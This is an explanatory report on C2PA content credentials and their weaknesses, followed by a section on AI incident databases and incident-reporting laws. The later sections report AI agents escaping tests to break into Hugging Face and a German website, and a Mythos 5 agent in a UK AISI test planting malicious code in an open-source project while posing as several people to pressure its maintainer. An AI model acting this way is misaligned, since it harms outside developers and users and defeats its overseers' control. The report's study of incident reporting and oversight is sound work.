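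### What small makers and newsrooms pay

The specification is free to use, and each certificate authority sets its own prices. Grove, who runs SSL.com, worries in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that tougher approval rules will exclude small developers. SSL.com offers approved products a free lower-level certificate for one year and charges larger customers for support and other services. Even with a free certificate, a developer still has to build a product that meets the requirements and document its security.

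A newsroom can avoid the approval process by using software that C2PA has already approved. The software signs the manifest, and the newsroom adds a second signature to identify itself as the publisher. IPTC says the publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. It expects most of the expense to come from fitting the signing system into the newsroom's daily work.

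The second signature depends on a separate registry, IPTC's Verified News Publishers List. A publisher answers questions about its company and news output, and IPTC decides whether to admit it. IPTC confirms that the applicant publishes news but does not judge whether the news is accurate. Because the registry is separate, IPTC rather than technology companies decides who counts as a news publisher.

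C2PA also has a third list, an interim trust list that it used for its early products and froze on 1 January 2026. C2PA allows checking tools to keep accepting signatures from that list but does not require them to, so an unaltered older photograph may pass in one tool and fail in another.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added a test version of Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. The photographer Adam Horshack soon discovered that the camera could combine an unsigned picture with another and sign the result, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He also got the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

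Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Later that month it told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation itself to November.

Nikon stopped the service quickly, but people who saw a forged picture might not learn of the revocation. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the AI image's signature as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

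The difference arose partly because C2PA, for privacy reasons, does not require tools to check for revoked certificates. In the method it permits, the tool queries the authority about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA has forbidden the more private method, in which the tool downloads a list of all revoked certificates. The authority would then not know which certificate was being checked, so privacy is a weak reason for making the check optional.

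C2PA recommends that the signing product save proof that its certificate was in good standing when it signed. This would not have exposed Horshack's forgery, because Nikon's certificate was still in good standing then. Nikon's withdrawal of certificates was also harsh on photographers whose genuine pictures relied on them.

Nikon made the decision itself, but others can also remove a signer. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate, and C2PA can drop an authority or a product from its lists. Dropping an authority would be drastic because it could affect every product the authority had certified. According to Trust Over IP, participants' agreements with C2PA govern any disputes.

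Credentials can also stop working without anyone removing the signer from the list. Golaszewski and colleagues tested an image from a pilot scheme run by the office of Arizona's secretary of state, which oversees the state's elections. The same file passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. A trusted timestamp, an outside service's confirmation that a signature existed at a given time, can keep a credential usable after its certificate expires. But when the researchers replaced the timestamp on one signed image, the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning that it might not be the original.

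C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers consider the system promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### Whether platforms keep and show credentials

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its credentials disclosed the use of AI. The Post then uploaded the clip to eight social platforms with their default settings. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, in a description they had to click to open.

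Two larger audits found the same weakness and measured how often platforms fail, which a test with one clip cannot do. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In Indicator's follow-up in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

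Some platforms missed AI-generated images because they looked for only some of the available marks. According to IPTC, Pinterest recognised the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's, although both companies use C2PA. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's generator that Instagram recognised, because Meta stores the information in a different part of the file.

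These audits checked for labels, but a platform can show a label without preserving the evidence behind it. LinkedIn, for example, marks pictures that arrive with valid credentials and lets users click for details. But it removes the credentials from the copy it displays, so users cannot check that copy with another tool.

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee and own several of the platforms that removed the credentials in the Washington Post's test. No public evidence shows that the committee has kept a competitor off the trust list. Its members have a clearer conflict of interest in that they can endorse the standard without fully supporting it in their own products. C2PA can refuse to approve a camera, but it has no comparable power over a social network that discards the camera's signature.

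### How to recover a lost manifest

Platforms usually make a smaller copy of each uploaded picture, and this may unintentionally remove the manifest. A screenshot also lacks the manifest because it is a new file. C2PA's signatures reveal changes to a manifest but cannot prevent someone from removing it.

A lost manifest can be found in two ways if the signer has stored a copy online. The first uses an invisible watermark, which hides an identifier in the picture. If the customer's photograph had one, the shop's tool could extract the identifier and use it to look up the manifest. The second uses a fingerprint, which doesn't change the picture. Software computes a description of the picture's visual features and searches a database for a close match. The match can be the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

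Both methods can survive cropping and screenshots, but neither always works. IPTC warns of missed and false matches. Watermark makers tend to keep their methods secret, because someone who knows how a watermark works can remove it more easily. Adobe has published the details of its TrustMark system, so TrustMark is useful against accidental loss but not against a determined forger. *Media Integrity and Authentication* also discusses attacks that make genuine content look fake.

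Recovery also requires more registries. C2PA keeps a list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods but does not run a central store of manifests. Separate companies can run the stores and set their own rules on privacy and how long to keep entries. If one of these stores closed, its watermarks would still be in the pictures but would no longer lead to a manifest. Checking tools also have to query several competing systems, although the market may be consolidating. Google adds its SynthID watermark to generated images alongside C2PA credentials, and OpenAI has announced that it will use SynthID too.

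### Whether labels change what viewers believe

The largest study of C2PA labels on news pictures, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues), tested 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw previews of six articles, half from a widely trusted source and half from a less trusted one. Some previews had no label, and the others had labels with increasing amounts of information about the picture. Participants then rated their trust in the source from 1 to 7.

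| Label under the picture | Rise in trust in the source, in points |
|---|---|
| A logo only | 0.13 |
| The source, date and location | 0.29 |
| Full details, including how the source checked the picture | 0.50 |

The fullest label raised average trust from about 3.9 to about 4.4. The effect was real but small, and labels explained only about 2% of the variation in each person's ratings. Trust rose slightly more for less trusted sources. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference.

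The experiment included no AI-generated pictures, so it did not measure whether labels help people recognise fakes. The researchers also filled some gaps in the pictures' histories with details they wrote themselves and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants therefore trusted a source more after reading details that nobody had verified. A forged credential might be just as persuasive, which makes Adobe's failure to flag the forged Nikon image more serious.

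Feng and colleagues tested provenance labels in a simulated social media feed in a 2023 experiment with 595 people in Britain and the United States. The labels made participants more suspicious of deceptive pictures and videos. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest ones. Expired certificates and inconsistent checking tools could therefore harm publishers that have done nothing wrong.

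Trattner and colleagues also cite BBC research in which 83% of participants reported more trust after seeing the labels and 96% found them useful. That research covered only the BBC's own website and was not peer-reviewed. All of these studies asked people to look at labels, whereas someone scrolling a real feed may ignore them.

### Rules in China, the EU and California

Governments have begun to require marks on AI-generated content, but they give different bodies the power to decide what a proper mark is.

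| Rule | Applies from | Who has to act | Who defines the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and people who post AI content | The state, through a compulsory national standard |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market | Suppliers of AI generators and organisations that publish deepfakes | The suppliers, with guidance from a voluntary code |
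| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for large AI generators, 1 January 2027 for large platforms, 1 January 2028 for new cameras and phones | The companies behind these products and platforms | Partly the law itself and partly established standards bodies, which in practice favours C2PA |

China's labeling rules apply to both the AI services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it. A service must add a visible label in many cases, and must also embed in the file a hidden label that identifies the service. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI. Services must also submit information about their labels when they go through the Chinese filing system. The standard does not require a digital signature, so someone could copy another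 company's details into a false label. China relies on penalties and the platforms' own checks to prevent this, while C2PA relies on cryptography.

The EU requires suppliers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines but does not prescribe a technology, so suppliers can replace one that fails. Its voluntary code of practice recommends combining C2PA credentials with watermarks, according to IPTC. Article 50 does not oblige social platforms to preserve the marks, so people might see no sign of AI in a post even if the supplier complied fully. The EU's approach therefore does little about the problem that the Washington Post found.

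From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users what they find. Platforms also must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to give owners the option of recording such data.

The Californian law could give C2PA much more influence than a voluntary standard normally has. If platforms look mainly for C2PA credentials, they may largely ignore signatures from a camera maker that fails C2PA's approval process. The law gives that company no public body to which it can appeal. California's attorney general can enforce the platforms' duties but does not supervise the trust list. An independent appeals process and regular technical audits would therefore matter more as the platform rules take effect.

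### The risk to journalists and activists

The information that helps a newsroom trust a picture can also help the police find the person who took it. A camera may record the place and exact time. If it always signs with the same certificate, someone could link several anonymous pictures to one device. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, examines the credentials as a new source of data for companies to store and use, as well as the identity systems that connect to C2PA from outside its core standard.

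Supporters reply that the core standard does not name the photographer and that nobody has to record a location. Google designed the Pixel 10 to use a new key and certificate for each picture, which makes pictures from one phone harder to link. The standard also lets an editor remove sensitive details from the history, although IPTC concedes that many tools do not yet support this well.

For now, IPTC recommends that publishers remove all earlier credentials before publication and add a new manifest with only the facts they will vouch for. A source can prove their identity privately to a newspaper, which then signs the picture in its own name. Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, thinks complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible, but says this arrangement works well if the newspaper uses certified tools.

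This protects a source who can reach a newsroom they trust, although readers must then trust the newsroom about everything that happened before publication. It does not help an activist who posts a video directly from a demonstration. The activist can leave the credentials off, which is safe as long as viewers don't read anything into their absence. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually signal that content may be untrustworthy. If platforms adopted that view, they would cast doubt on the witnesses who have the strongest reasons to stay anonymous.

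## Databases of AI incidents

An incident database collects accounts of harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused. An incident gets an entry only if someone notices the harm and suspects AI. Three public databases gather these accounts, but they have no legal power to demand them. Newer laws in the EU and several US states require AI companies to report the most serious incidents to officials, mostly in confidence.

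### Three voluntary collections

McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an old one. According to Atherton (2026), the editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, the last of which was 1618.

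AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", has a wider scope. It would include a public row over face recognition cameras in a school, for example, even if the cameras had not yet misidentified anyone. Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started AIAAIC in 2019.

The third collection, from the OECD, relies on software instead of editors.

| Collection | Operator and funding | What counts | How entries arrive | Size |
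|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit seeking sponsors and donations | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves AI | Public submissions, checked by editors | Numbered up to 1618 in July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | An independent project that depends largely on volunteers | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Volunteers and public submissions | More than 850 entries in 2022 |
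| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards") | Language models sort news articles | 10 or 30 new entries a day |

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives both daily rates in the last row. The lower rate would produce about 3,650 entries a year, and the higher almost 11,000.

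The monitor starts with a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model uses three articles from leading outlets to write the title and summary and identify the type of harm.

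The OECD's monitor is fast and cheap, but the OECD does not verify the articles. It also warns that an article published more than four days after the event will probably become a separate entry, so a scandal that unfolds slowly may appear several times. The monitor also uses OpenAI's models to classify news about OpenAI's products. People could check for bias by classifying a sample of the articles themselves.

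The AI Incident Database has a different weakness, its funding. Its managers doubt that charitable grants suit routine maintenance, and they hope to partner with companies that sell risk and compliance services. These companies have less reason than AI developers to hide incidents, but they profit when businesses worry about AI, and they might prefer categories that match what they sell.

### Why the counts mislead

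If the furniture shop quietly refunded the customer for the forty chairs, none of these databases would include the mistake. They depend mostly on journalists, so they contain more incidents that are new, dramatic or reported in a language the editors can read.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The rise could reflect more harm, more reporting or more work by the editors. Atherton's three-month batch included a cluster of cases from Kosovo and some older reports about self-driving cars, both of which reflect what the editors chose to research. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that even the totals for past years change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported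 by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can fall while the harm continues.

People also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In 2024, several of the AI Incident Database's editors reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and two schemes for classifying them, and found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous. A scam that uses the same faked video on a thousand victims could be one incident or a thousand, and the harm from a biased hiring program has no single date.

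A high rate of agreement between two people who classify incidents can also be deceptive. Suppose they sort 100 incidents into accidental and deliberate harm, and each of them labels 80 as accidental. If they agree on 80 incidents, that sounds good. But two people who assigned those labels at random would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

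(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.375 is fairly weak. The OECD's description of its method gives no comparable figure for its language models.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method seems to suit incident databases.

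Suppose one list holds 200 incidents, another holds 150, and 30 appear in both. The first list therefore contains 30 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is:

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together hold 320 different incidents, so 680 would be missing from both. But the calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news violate this assumption. If only 400 of the 1,000 incidents reached the press, and both lists drew at random from those 400, they would share about 75 incidents. The formula would then give 200 × 150 / 75 = 400, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 600.

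Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the lists describe the same incidents so differently that a researcher recognises only 15 of the 30 shared ones, the estimate doubles to 2,000. A common incident number would prevent that error, but finding the incidents that the press missed would still require another source.

### What companies have to report

Compulsory reports could be a source for incident databases. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as software that scores welfare claimants (Article 73), and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (Article 55). These incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

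| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | No regular summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular summary |
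| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The new office in the state's financial regulator | A yearly report |

A voluntary EU code for the largest models sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, where Article 55 of the AI Act gives only a vague deadline for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 will probably cover little until the postponed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. Under both articles, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

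California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The agency must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

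The threshold for reporting is high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California Assembly analysis defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

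This leaves out incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to file a report only if its model has deceived someone or become more dangerous, although officials need the report to find out whether either has happened. They would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards, even when no harm resulted, and would let regulators adjust the list of reportable events.

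California's first official summary is due after 1 January 2027, so no published figures yet show whether the scheme works. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs more information about serious incidents. It treats sorting reports by urgency as one of the main choices the state still has to make.

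### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane later crashed.

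The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a report.
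2. Analysts read it and may phone the pilot to ask what happened.
3. NASA cuts off the strip with the pilot's name, stamps it and posts it back as proof that the pilot reported.
4. NASA warns the FAA and others of any urgent hazard without naming the pilot, and adds the anonymous account to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, the pilot can show the strip and avoid a penalty.

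The protection in the last step applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, had no violation in the previous five years, and made the mistake unintentionally. NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. The FAA pays for the system, which has received more than 2 million reports.

Airlines must also report accidents immediately to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. The confidential system therefore supplements crash investigations with reports of near misses that officials would otherwise not hear about.

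The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI reporting hub modelled partly on this system, using the OECD's broad definitions. But AI companies have different fears from pilots. McGregor explains that a company's written account of a harm may become evidence in a lawsuit, because its opponents can demand internal documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting. Even if a regulator promises not to fine a company that reports, customers can still sue. To address that risk, a legislature would have to keep the reports out of court while leaving victims free to prove the facts in other ways.

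Anonymity is also harder to preserve for AI developers than for pilots, because hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States but only a handful of companies train the largest models. Removing the developer's name from an account of agents that escaped a test and broke into a model-sharing site would not keep the developer anonymous for long.

AI companies have so far chosen their own neutral investigators, mainly METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR wide access to investigate three break-ins by its models, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its staff to share confidential information. OpenAI was more restrictive. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to an 18-day period of its agents' activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine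 how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. NASA and the accident investigators don't have to negotiate such terms with airlines.

### The UK institute's test in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its systems. It was testing how well several models, with internet access and without some safeguards, could attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, over the previous three days an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and found no resulting harm.

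The UK AISI cybertesting incident would be hard to record consistently in a database. AISI counted 19 improper actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. It stressed that these were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers only the nine runs that involved Anthropic's own model. One careful editor could record a single incident, while another could record two because two companies' models were involved.

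No AI reporting law seems to have required anyone to disclose the incident. California requires developers to report certain incidents, but nobody was injured in this one, and the law's fourth category covers deception of the developer, whereas this agent deceived outsiders. The EU's definition of a reportable incident requires serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. Older laws may still matter, since The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* raised possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act. The government department that oversees AISI did not immediately say whether anyone had told the police.

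AISI still contacted GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, AISI also told Anthropic, OpenAI, the maintainer and Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had publicly warned that the code was malicious. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and a follow-up in October on why the model had acted as it did (AISI, 2026).

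Demir had not known he was arguing with software. When two accounts disagreed with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then tested the code safely and confirmed he was right, and the maintainer rejected the code.

Agent identifiers could have helped at that point. If both accounts had carried IDs that led to the same deployer, Demir and the maintainer would have seen that the second opinion was not independent, and they could have alerted AISI before its own security team noticed. But the agent was posing as several people, so it would not have identified itself voluntarily. GitHub would have had to require every account to prove that it belonged to a person or a registered agent, which would burden millions of honest users and end anonymous contributions. AISI could instead have made its own network sign everything its agents sent, but that would have worked only for traffic that the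 agent could not disguise.

A valid ID might even have done some harm, because a maintainer who saw that a contribution came from a British government institute might have trusted it more. Two people protected the project by reading the code, and malicious code is equally dangerous whoever wrote it.

As in the WorkOS case, an ID could have shortened the search for the source of the Hugging Face attack if the agents had presented one. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the agents days before OpenAI linked them to its own testing.

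### Candour and public access

AISI's openness let other laboratories check their own tests for the same faults. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the Hugging Face case, where outside experts, including employees of competitors, quickly identified what OpenAI had left out of its first account.

Openness can hurt a company, though. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in voluntarily, and in November California's attorney general sued it, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may well be justified, since Hugging Face had done nothing to invite the attack. But lawyers at other companies could conclude that saying less is safer. Voluntary disclosure was already incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company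 had not made public, in which agents took over a German website in May.

California keeps AI incident reports confidential, but it doesn't promise companies leniency in return, and the public will get only combined figures. A count of deception reports would not help an engineer prevent another case. NASA's database is more useful because it contains an account of each mistake. A better scheme for AI would keep the first report confidential while the danger continued, tell the people affected immediately, and later publish an account of what failed. Readers could often guess the company, so lawmakers would have to protect the report from use in court instead of relying on anonymity.

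That protection should be narrow. It should cover honest mistakes, comparable to a pilot misreading a chart, but not a company that ignores repeated warnings. Aviation does not excuse deliberate violations either.

### One format or one database

The OECD has argued that the world needs a shared method of reporting and a central repository for all incidents. A single database would make incidents easier to count and spare researchers from matching entries across databases. But it would also require governments to give confidential reports to a common operator. The near-closure of the CVE list of software flaws showed the danger of depending on one body with one funder.

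A shared format is easier to achieve. McGregor says that the OECD's common reporting framework has led to work on formal standards at two international bodies. With a standard form, a developer could describe an incident once and send the report to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and New York, and each authority could keep its own records confidential. California's law similarly lets the state recognise an equivalent federal reporting rule, so that a developer who follows the federal rule counts as complying with California's. A drawback is that the report might then go only to the federal government.

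Some differences should probably remain because, as McGregor notes, security specialists and product safety specialists want different information. A security team wants to know how the attacker got in and whether the vulnerability is still open, while someone investigating a biased hiring program needs to know who was disadvantaged. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where officials have decades of experience and companies are less afraid of liability. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

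A common format would remove duplicates only if it included a common incident number. Without one, a researcher could count the same break-in three times if California, the EU and the AI Incident Database each described it under a different heading. The first body to receive a report could assign the number, and the others could add it to their own entries, even secret ones. The form would also need fields for the model, the product and the deployer, using the same identifiers as other registries. The furniture shop could then search for the agent that ordered forty chairs and find out whether it had done the same elsewhere.
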